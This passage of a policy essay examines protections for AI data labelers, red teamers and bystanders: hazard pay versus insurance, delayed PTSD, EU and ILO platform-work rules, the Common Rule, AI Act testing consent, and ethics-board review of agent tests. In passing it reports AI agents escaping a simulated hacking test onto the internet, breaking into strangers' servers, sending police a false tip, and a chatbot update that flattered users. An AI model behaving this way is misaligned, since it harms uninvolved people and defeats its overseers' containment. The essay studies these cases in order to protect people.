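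A percentage bonus would shortchange low-paid workers. If the risk is worth a dollar an hour, a 10 percent premium would give a worker earning $2 an hour only 20 cents for it, and give one earning $20 an hour $2. Illness from the work may cost less in Nairobi, where wages and medical fees are lower, but part of that saving comes from workers going without treatment, which is no reason to pay them less for the risk.

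The labelers in Nairobi received a supplement of $70 a month, or about 39 cents an hour. That would have covered the hypothetical illness only if at most about one worker in 50 developed it over 1,000 hours.

American and European crowdworkers also want higher pay. One participant in *Worker Discretion Advised* earned $12.50 an hour for sensitive tasks, and others thought $30 to $50 would be fair. A designer suggested that platforms charge 2 to 5 percent more for such work. Even if workers received the whole increase, it would add at most 63 cents to that participant's hourly pay. The researchers paid every participant $30 for a session of about an hour, more than twice that worker's hourly rate.

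A more basic flaw of hazard pay is that everyone receives it but only some people fall ill. If 20 people do the invented job, each gets $1,000 in hazard pay and, on average, one of them has a $20,000 medical bill. That person is $19,000 short, but the $20,000 spent on hazard pay would have covered the whole bill if it had gone into an insurance fund. Hazard pay makes sense for unpleasantness that everyone feels, but it is a poor substitute for insurance.

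### Can the pay be too high?

Some designers worried that better pay would attract people who shouldn't do the work. One thought that people sensitive to disturbing content would take the task "without even looking back". Another proposed paying more for the worst tasks without advertising it. That would remove the temptation but also hide the extra pay from people deciding whether to accept.

Research ethicists call this danger undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it leads people to misjudge a serious risk. It differs from coercion, which involves a threat to make someone worse off. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Ending Concerns About Undue Inducement* (2004) that the worry is mostly misplaced, because money can't tempt anyone into an unreasonably risky study if an ethics board has already rejected all such studies. Crowdwork often has no such board, so the argument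 is less reassuring there.

In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021), Scott Halpern and colleagues randomly varied the payment they offered patients to join two real trials, from nothing to $500. They found no evidence that larger payments made people less sensitive to risk. But one trial concerned smoking and the other walking after a hospital stay, so the result may not hold for months of looking at abuse.

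Fairness is one reason to pay research volunteers well. They give up time and accept discomfort to produce something that other people will use, while the researchers draw salaries. Low payments also don't relieve the pressure of poverty. If a study pays $10 instead of $40, people who badly need money may still join and get less for the same discomfort.

High payments give applicants a reason to hide a condition that would exclude them, such as the trauma symptoms that ruled out seven people in the Korean study. Researchers can weaken that incentive by paying everyone for the screening, even those they exclude.

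### Illness that appears after the contract ends

PTSD can start late. Psychiatrists diagnose it "with delayed expression" when a patient does not meet the full criteria until at least six months after the event. A crowdworker's task may last an hour, and a labeling contract may end within weeks. Counseling that stops with the contract misses everyone who falls ill afterward, including people who have also lost their income.

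Crowdworkers have little support even while they are working. One task designer in *Locating Risk* was surprised when a worker said a task had given him PTSD. Some designers list a helpline, but a participant in *Worker Discretion Advised* objected that whoever sets the task should provide help themselves rather than send workers to another organization.

A company that exposes people to such material should therefore pay for treatment for a fixed period after their last shift. It should also give them a record of how long they worked and what kinds of content they handled, which a doctor could use to judge whether the work made them ill. A non-disclosure agreement should not stop them from showing the record to a doctor or a court.

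No-fault compensation, modeled on workers' compensation, is the most practical way to pay for this care. Employees don't have to prove fault, but they usually give up the right to sue in exchange, and the payments follow fixed scales that can be well below what a court would award. This can still be a good trade for a moderator who might otherwise wait years for a trial.

Claimants still have to show that the work caused the illness, which is hard for a crowdworker who has done tasks for 30 clients. Ontario addressed a similar problem in 2016 with a law that presumes first responders' PTSD comes from the job unless someone proves otherwise. Legislators could extend such a presumption to anyone who has done a minimum number of hours of safety content work.

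Clients could finance a fund for crowdworkers through a levy on each hour of sensitive work, but the rate would be hard to set. A 1 percent risk of the invented illness would justify 20 cents an hour, while a 20 percent risk would justify $4, twice the lower wage. Findings from existing studies of moderators vary too widely to show which rate is right, so the fund would have to start with a guess and adjust it as claims came in.

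Research volunteers can have even less protection than employees. For studies that carry more than minimal risk, US federal rules require researchers to tell volunteers whether compensation for injury is available, but don't require them to provide any.

### Is a poor job worse than none?

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can benefit both sides and still exploit one of them. If the only tow-truck driver for miles charges a motorist stranded in a blizzard ten times the usual price, the motorist is better off paying than freezing, but the driver has taken unfair advantage of the emergency. For Wertheimer, a fair price is roughly what informed people would agree on in a competitive market.

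By that standard, low pay in Nairobi isn't automatically exploitative. Sama said it paid almost double what other moderation firms in East Africa did, which would put its wages above the local market rate. But the standard also requires that workers know what they are agreeing to, so a job advertised as "customer service" that involves watching suicides doesn't meet it, whatever the wage.

Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher at the University of San Diego, has defended companies that offer poor jobs in poor countries, notably in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). He draws on a puzzle that Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. If a job leaves workers better off, they accept it freely and nobody else suffers, it seems odd to condemn the company that offers it more harshly than the thousands of companies that offer those workers nothing. The OpenAI contract in Nairobi gives this argument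 some support, since the labelers were poorer after Sama canceled the work.

Jeremy Snyder replied in *Needs Exploitation* (2008) that employers have duties to their workers that strangers don't have. On this view, a company that relies on a Kenyan labeler all day owes her a decent living, while a firm with no staff in Kenya does not. Zwolinski's side can answer that companies will hire fewer people if hiring brings expensive duties.

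Michael Kates made a different objection in *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Limits of Choice* (2015). Each worker may accept a bad offer because someone else would otherwise take it, even though all of them would prefer a rule against such offers. Their acceptance is then poor evidence that they would oppose regulation. A rule can still hurt workers if the employer leaves, as Meta did when it moved moderation from Kenya to Ghana. That risk should be smaller where wages are a small part of the price. By TIME's figures, the labelers in Nairobi took home at most 16 percent of the hourly rate OpenAI paid.

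The risk of illness also means the job may not leave workers better off. If the $2 worker in the invented example could earn $1.50 elsewhere, she gains $500 in wages over 1,000 hours but takes on an expected illness cost of $1,000, so on average she ends up $500 worse off. Nineteen workers in 20 still end up better off, which helps explain why the offer looks good to people who take it. If the employer covered the cost of the illness, the average worker would be better off too.

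Zwolinski's argument is strong against banning such jobs but much weaker against setting minimum terms for them. Advertising a job honestly costs almost nothing. A company that can afford to insure its workers can't defend an uninsured job as better than no job, because it could have offered an insured one.

### Labor rules in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, is the most detailed law on these terms. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries. People hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those the platform hires directly, which can mean holding both the platform and the intermediary liable.

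Governments had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of it. Unions warn that some of the other countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

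*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not even published a draft by the eve of the deadline. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, as it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. But a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until it becomes national law, so a freelancer in Berlin who trains chatbots for Outlier can't yet use the new presumption against the platform.

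The directive will leave gaps even after every country has adopted it. It applies only to work done in the EU, so a labeler in Nairobi gains nothing from it even if the client is in Paris. The presumption of employment also doesn't cover social security cases unless a country chooses to include them, and in some countries those cases include work injury claims.

According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, platforms must assess whether their automated management systems endanger employees' mental health, and may not use those systems to put undue pressure on workers. These rules could help a labeler with a punishing quota, but they don't cover the content of the passages.

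One of the directive's privacy rules could work against red teamers. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. This stops a platform from marking someone as fragile and giving her less work, but it also appears to rule out software that would detect a tester's distress and suggest a break.

The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, could apply to workers outside Europe. Human Rights Watch reports that it covers online work such as data labeling and content moderation. Delegates adopted it on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and Britain abstained. The treaty takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so it can't come into force before June 2027.

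Countries that ratify must act to prevent occupational diseases among platform workers. They must also let workers leave a situation "without suffering undue consequences" if they reasonably believe it is an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. This would plainly cover a courier who refuses to ride through a flood, but a moderator, whose harm often builds up over months, would have to argue that the next video is an imminent danger.

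Leaving could still cost the moderator money. The ILO text guarantees whatever pay is due under the law or the contract, and a contract can make payment depend on finishing the task. Only employees are entitled to the minimum wage, though governments must consider extending it to others. Social security also depends on employment status, so a self-employed labeler gets the same coverage as other self-employed people, which may not include injury insurance.

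The treaty also doesn't expressly require platforms to warn workers about disturbing material. The ILO ran out of time to finish a planned non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, so negotiators could still add a call for such warnings to it.

Content moderators have made more specific demands. In a survey of 206 moderators for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, 80.7 percent said their employer needed to do more to support their mental health. UNI and an international alliance of moderators' unions then proposed eight protocols for companies to sign. The first, set out in UNI's *Tech Workers Rising*, would strictly limit the time moderators spend on harmful content and require blurring, grayscale and excerpts. Interaksyon's *Content moderators for Big Tech unite to tackle mental trauma* lists other demands, including realistic quotas, round-the-clock counseling,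 living wages and the right to join a union.

The protocols have no legal force. Telus said it already complied with them, and Meta said it audits contractors to check that they provide the required on-site support. Yet UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* accuses Telus of firing union activists who moderated TikTok in Turkey. Telus replied that a report by Turkey's labor ministry had found the dismissals were based on performance, according to Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*. The ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the union is right, Telus broke one of the protocols it says it follows, and neither its own statement nor a client's audit reliably shows whether it complies.

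## Who should review tests that put people at risk

A university ethics board approved the Korean experiment on red teamers, but companies can assign the same work for months without asking any board. American law allows this because the federal rules on research bind only some institutions and protect only the people a study collects data about.

### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule is a set of regulations on human research that US federal agencies share. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) applies it to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Under HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a university with a federal grant must certify before work begins that a review board has approved the study, unless the study is exempt. A company that pays for its own tests usually has no such duty. Stricter state laws still apply.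 Maryland, for example, holds all research on people to the federal standard, whoever funds it.

The rule's definitions would exclude a lot of red teaming even without the funding condition. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by dealing with the person and then using or analyzing the information, or by handling private information that identifies the person.

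A board may have to review a questionnaire about how testing affects people but not the testing itself. Suppose a university bound by the rule pays a woman to red-team a chatbot. The project is probably research if the researchers want to publish a paper on how chatbots fail, but probably not if they only want to fix one product. Either way, her transcripts are evidence about the chatbot, so on a strict reading she is not a human subject, however disturbing the chatbot's answers are. She becomes a human subject if the researchers then ask how she has been sleeping and analyze her replies.

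| Test, if a university bound by the rule ran it as research | What the data are about | Would a board have to see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers attack a chatbot | The chatbot | Probably not |
| Reviewers report their mood after reading the attacks | The reviewers | Yes |
| Graduates answer questionnaires before and after provoking insults | The graduates | Yes |
| Users rate two versions of a chatbot | The chatbot and the users' preferences | Arguable |
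| An agent sends the police a false tip | The agent | Probably not |

Bystanders get the least protection under this definition. Anthropic did not intend to study any data from the detectives in Philadelphia, so the rule would not have covered them even if Anthropic had been a university.

### Research subjects or research staff?

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) tries to settle when crowdworkers who supply machine learning data count as human subjects. It cites a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers from leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, of which only 14 mentioned ethics board review or an exemption. Some of the other 689 may have had a review and not reported it. But many studies that qualify for an exemption still have to go to a board, because researchers are not allowed to declare their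 own studies exempt.

Universities give their researchers conflicting advice about what counts as human subjects research. Whittier College suggests that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count, since the questions are about menus. Loyola University counts nearly any project that involves surveys or interviews and ends in a publication.

Crowdworkers are clearly human subjects when researchers study their behavior. In one experiment, researchers paid crowdworkers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, offered some of them another 15 cents for each question that fooled a model, and compared how the two groups behaved. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a worker who tags nouns and verbs to train a model is not a human subject. Researchers often do this tagging themselves when the dataset is small, and nobody considers them subjects of their own research. The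 same task should get the same classification whoever does it. Supplying data for a study is not enough to make someone a subject, since laboratory assistants do that too.

This convincingly explains what "human subject" means, but it doesn't show that the worker is safe. A salaried researcher who tags abusive text can probably take a break and see a doctor on the employer's insurance, while a crowdworker may be able to do neither. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who aren't subjects can still come to harm, and they want employment and workplace safety law to protect them, but many crowdworkers fall outside that law too. The paper's funding is relevant to that recommendation, since some of it came from Meta and from Amazon, which owns Mechanical Turk.

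The paper also identifies two ways to avoid review without changing what the workers experience. The first is for one team to collect data and release it without the workers' names, and for another team to use it to study the workers. Neither team might need approval, because the team collecting the data doesn't analyze the workers and the team analyzing it never deals with them. Researchers have already done this with harmless material, using public datasets to train a model that predicts which crowdworker wrote a passage. The second way is for a single team to collect the data and study the workers under separate plans.

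Red teaming makes these loopholes more worrying. Kaushik and colleagues describe a 2020 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The project's researchers also sorted the workers' messages by type of offensive language, which would let someone else study which workers were most inclined to abuse, or best at it. People who typed slurs because the task called for them could then become subjects of that research.

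Kaushik and colleagues would close the first loophole by adding "releases" to the federal definition, so that researchers would need approval to release information about people as well as to analyze it. That wouldn't help if a single team keeps its data private, so they also want boards to review related studies together. This is hard in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data. Neither change would cover privately funded companies, or testers whose transcripts nobody uses to study the testers themselves.

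### A warning passed to a contractor

Companies also leave the welfare of testers to suppliers. *SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the South Korean company KT built a set of 17,278 risky prompts and 35,615 responses to make Korean-language models safer. The prompts cover subjects such as suicide by poison, illegal guns and how to bully a colleague. KT hired crowdworkers through a specialist data company, partly to score responses for safety from 0 to 4.

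The paper's ethics statement says such work can be distressing and exhausting. KT told the data company to warn the workers that they might see harmful content and explain the project's purpose. The data company set the pay and kept the workers' personal details, which it did not have to share with the researchers. KT used language models to write some of the responses, which reduced the workers' exposure. The statement gives no pay figure and mentions no ethics board, counseling or right to skip a prompt.

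Each of these decisions is defensible on its own. KT had a decent reason for not asking about the workers, since it thought its detailed guidelines would keep their backgrounds from affecting the data. But as far as the statement shows, KT ordered a warning without checking the warning's content or whether anyone could act on it. If a worker fell ill, KT might not know who she was. The data company knows its workers but didn't design the task, so it can't remove the worst prompts without its client's agreement.

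A board would have asked KT for the text of the warning, the hourly pay and the name of whoever handles complaints. KT could have gotten all three from its supplier in an afternoon. The company that designs the task should therefore remain responsible for obtaining a review, even when another company hires the people who do the task.

### Europe's consent rule

The European Union has gone further than the United States by requiring companies to get consent for one kind of test, real-world trials of high-risk AI systems before they go on the market (AI Act, Articles 60 and 61). These include many systems used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets national governments set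 up similar schemes for cars, aircraft and machinery.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces the conditions for such trials. A developer must send a plan to the national regulator and wait for approval, though in most cases the plan is approved automatically if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days. The trial can last six months and be extended once for six more. Qualified staff must oversee it, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Regulators can inspect without notice. The developer must report any serious incident and either limit the danger immediately or suspend the trial.

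Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out what participants must learn before they agree. For example, a developer testing a system that ranks CVs must tell a job applicant the purpose of the test, how long her part in it will last and how she can have the ranking disregarded. It must also give her a contact and a dated copy of her consent. She can refuse, or leave later, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The article also requires the developer to mention any "possible inconvenience", a phrase that understates the harm of missing out on a job because of a faulty ranking.

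The AI Act's testing rules would have helped few of the people in the eight cases. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, apart from real-world trials, so it doesn't cover most red teaming. OpenAI would not have needed consent for the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, because ChatGPT was already on the market and a general chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it. OpenAI's hacking test was supposed to stay inside a simulation, so it falls outside the Act's definition of a real-world trial even though the agents got out.

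artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* also leaves out bystanders. It gives the Act's definition of a subject as someone who participates in the test, and a pedestrian near a trial vehicle hasn't agreed to participate. The police may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided the test has no negative effect on the people involved and their data are deleted afterward. Article 60 doesn't itself require review by an ethics board, but it keeps any existing duty to consult one. Developers are liable for damage under ordinary law, so an injured person may still have to sue.

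The two articles have applied since August 2, 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the wider scope. The Omnibus postponed most other duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but not the testing rules. A developer running a trial today therefore needs its subjects' consent at least a year before its system must meet the standards the trial is meant to check.

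### Boards, grant panels, guidelines and resident assessors

The risk a test poses to people would be a better trigger for ethics review than whether the researchers are studying them. The Common Rule already has a suitable threshold in "minimal risk", meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A company would then need a review before asking someone to read descriptions of torture all day, even if that person is not a research subject. If Congress only extended the Common Rule to companies by removing its funding condition, ethics boards would review experiments like Facebook's altered news feeds but not most red teaming, because the data would still be about the model.

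Companies can set up their own reviews without waiting for Congress. Facebook created an internal review process after the outrage over its experiment. *Evolving the IRB* (2016), by Facebook employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, describes that process. Google DeepMind has a research ethics committee that includes academics from outside the company. Outside members matter because employees may hesitate to block a test by a colleague whose help they might soon need.

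Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers who want certain grants to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines replies, sometimes over several rounds, and the university releases the money only when the panel is satisfied. This fills a gap in the Common Rule, under which review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results. In *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported on the program's first 41 proposals. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58 percent thought the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These researchers' grants depended on the panel, and their opinions don't show that the process prevented harm.

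An AI company could similarly withhold computing power from a test until a panel has approved it. The panel would be well placed to consider bystanders. But a panel following Stanford's process would be less useful once a test was under way, because that process takes place before the work begins.

Guidelines on data work are the weakest remedy but the easiest to adopt. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI developers, asks companies to pay labelers at least a local living wage, run a pilot first, choose suitable workers, test the task instructions and give workers a way to communicate with them. The pilot is the most useful of these when labelers work with harmful content. If 3 of the first 12 labelers can't sleep afterward, the company can change the task before 300 people do it. But the guidelines are voluntary and don't protect a stranger whose server an AI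 agent enters.

Outside assessors have the best access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get access like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

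These rights to look and publish do not include the power to stop a test. Each of OpenAI's assessors also works within an agreed scope, which determines whether they may ask how many abusive transcripts a contractor read last week, or whether the company has told the owner of a server about a break-in. An expert in model behavior may not think to ask either question unless it is part of the job. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for example, focused on how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

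Outside scrutiny has already helped bystanders by accident, since Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering material for METR. Adding worker and bystander welfare to the assessors' scope would take little extra work, since they already have access to the logs. They could then check whether a company follows its board's decisions, which a board that meets once a month can't do.

### One test, reviewed

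A short review can be useful. Suppose a company plans 20,000 runs of an agent that does errands on live websites, such as comparing prices and filling in forms. Six contractors will read the transcripts that software flags as worrying. The company's board has five members, three of them outsiders, including a former data labeler.

The board first rules out websites where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those of hospitals, courts and the police. For the remaining sites, it defines an incident as any change the agent makes to a system whose owner hasn't agreed to the test. It sets the risk threshold at 0.05 expected incidents for the whole test, or about one incident in every 20 tests of this size.

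In 3,000 practice runs on copies of websites, the agent never tried to submit a form without permission, so the true rate of such attempts is probably below one in 1,000 (three divided by the number of clean runs). The company also staged 300 forbidden submissions to test its blocking software, which stopped them all, so the software probably misses fewer than one in 100. If both rates were that high, 20,000 live runs would produce, on average, 20 attempts and 0.2 incidents, four times the limit. The board therefore allows 5,000 live runs and requires the other 15,000 to be done on the copies.

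The calculation assumes that the blocking software works as well on the agent's own attempts as on the staged ones, but an agent might find a method that nobody staged. The board therefore set a stopping rule that ends all live runs immediately after one confirmed incident. The runs also pause at the tenth blocked attempt, because the board expected only five in the worst case, and ten or more would then occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

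The injury plan covers outsiders and contractors separately. Staff check the logs every day and tell anyone affected within three days of finding an incident. The company sets aside money to repay outsiders' reasonable costs, and they don't have to prove fault. Contractors can skip any transcript without losing pay, and the company will pay for treatment if the work makes them ill within a year of their last shift.

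The plan names one person who can stop the test, and a deputy for nights and weekends. For this role, the board chooses a security manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the model's launch date. She receives every alert, along with the history of earlier ones.

The decision fits on two pages. It expires if the company changes the model, gives the agent new tools or discovers that an earlier test escaped its limits. The last condition would have required OpenAI to get a new review before it resumed its cyber tests on July 7. A board might still have approved them, but it would have had to ask what else the agents could reach.

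### Slow boards and self-protective ones

Many researchers think poorly of ethics boards, with some justification. In 2007 the federal office that enforces the Common Rule held that a study of a safety checklist in Michigan's intensive care units needed fuller board review and patients' consent. Bloodstream infections in those units had fallen by about two-thirds. The surgeon Atul Gawande protested in *A Lifesaving Checklist* (2007) that the decision had shut the program down. The office relented early the next year. The legal scholar Carl Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that boards routinely delay useful research and that there is little evidence they prevent harm.

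Delay could be worse in AI safety, because companies often test a model in the last weeks before launch. If a review takes too long, a manager may cancel the test to keep the launch date, exposing users to a fault that a red teamer could have found. A rule that applied only to safety tests would make skipping them more likely, since an engineer could avoid the review that way. Companies should therefore have to show that they did the necessary tests and did them safely.

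Standing approvals would remove most of the delay. The Common Rule already allows expedited review for certain minimal-risk studies and for minor changes to approved ones. A company's board could approve a type of test once, such as text-only attacks by trained staff who choose their own topics, and let teams repeat it under the same conditions. Suppose a company runs 200 tests a year and a full review takes ten working days. Reviewing each test separately would add 2,000 working days of waiting in total. If standing approvals covered 180 of the tests, the total would fall to 200 working days.

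A team may keep calling a test routine after it has stopped being so. OpenAI's hacking tests probably looked routine until agents started reaching the internet in May. A standing approval should lapse after any escape or injury, and a board member should inspect a random sample of the tests that rely on one. For an urgent test, such as checking whether a newly discovered attack works on a model already in use, one member could give permission the same day and the full board could review it afterward. That shortcut should be available only when the test is contained and the testers have agreed to it.

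Boards may also protect the institution more than the people exposed. A company could use a signed form as a defense in court, and a board of employees might care most about bad publicity. The Zurich committee could only advise, and researchers went ahead on Reddit without following its recommendations. A company's board therefore needs the power to stop a test, as well as a majority of outsiders on fixed terms. It should also publish its decisions, with dangerous details removed, and take complaints directly from contractors and members of the public. Even then, the company would pay the board's members and supply most of their information, so a regulator or an assessor would have to compare the tests the board approved with those the company ran.
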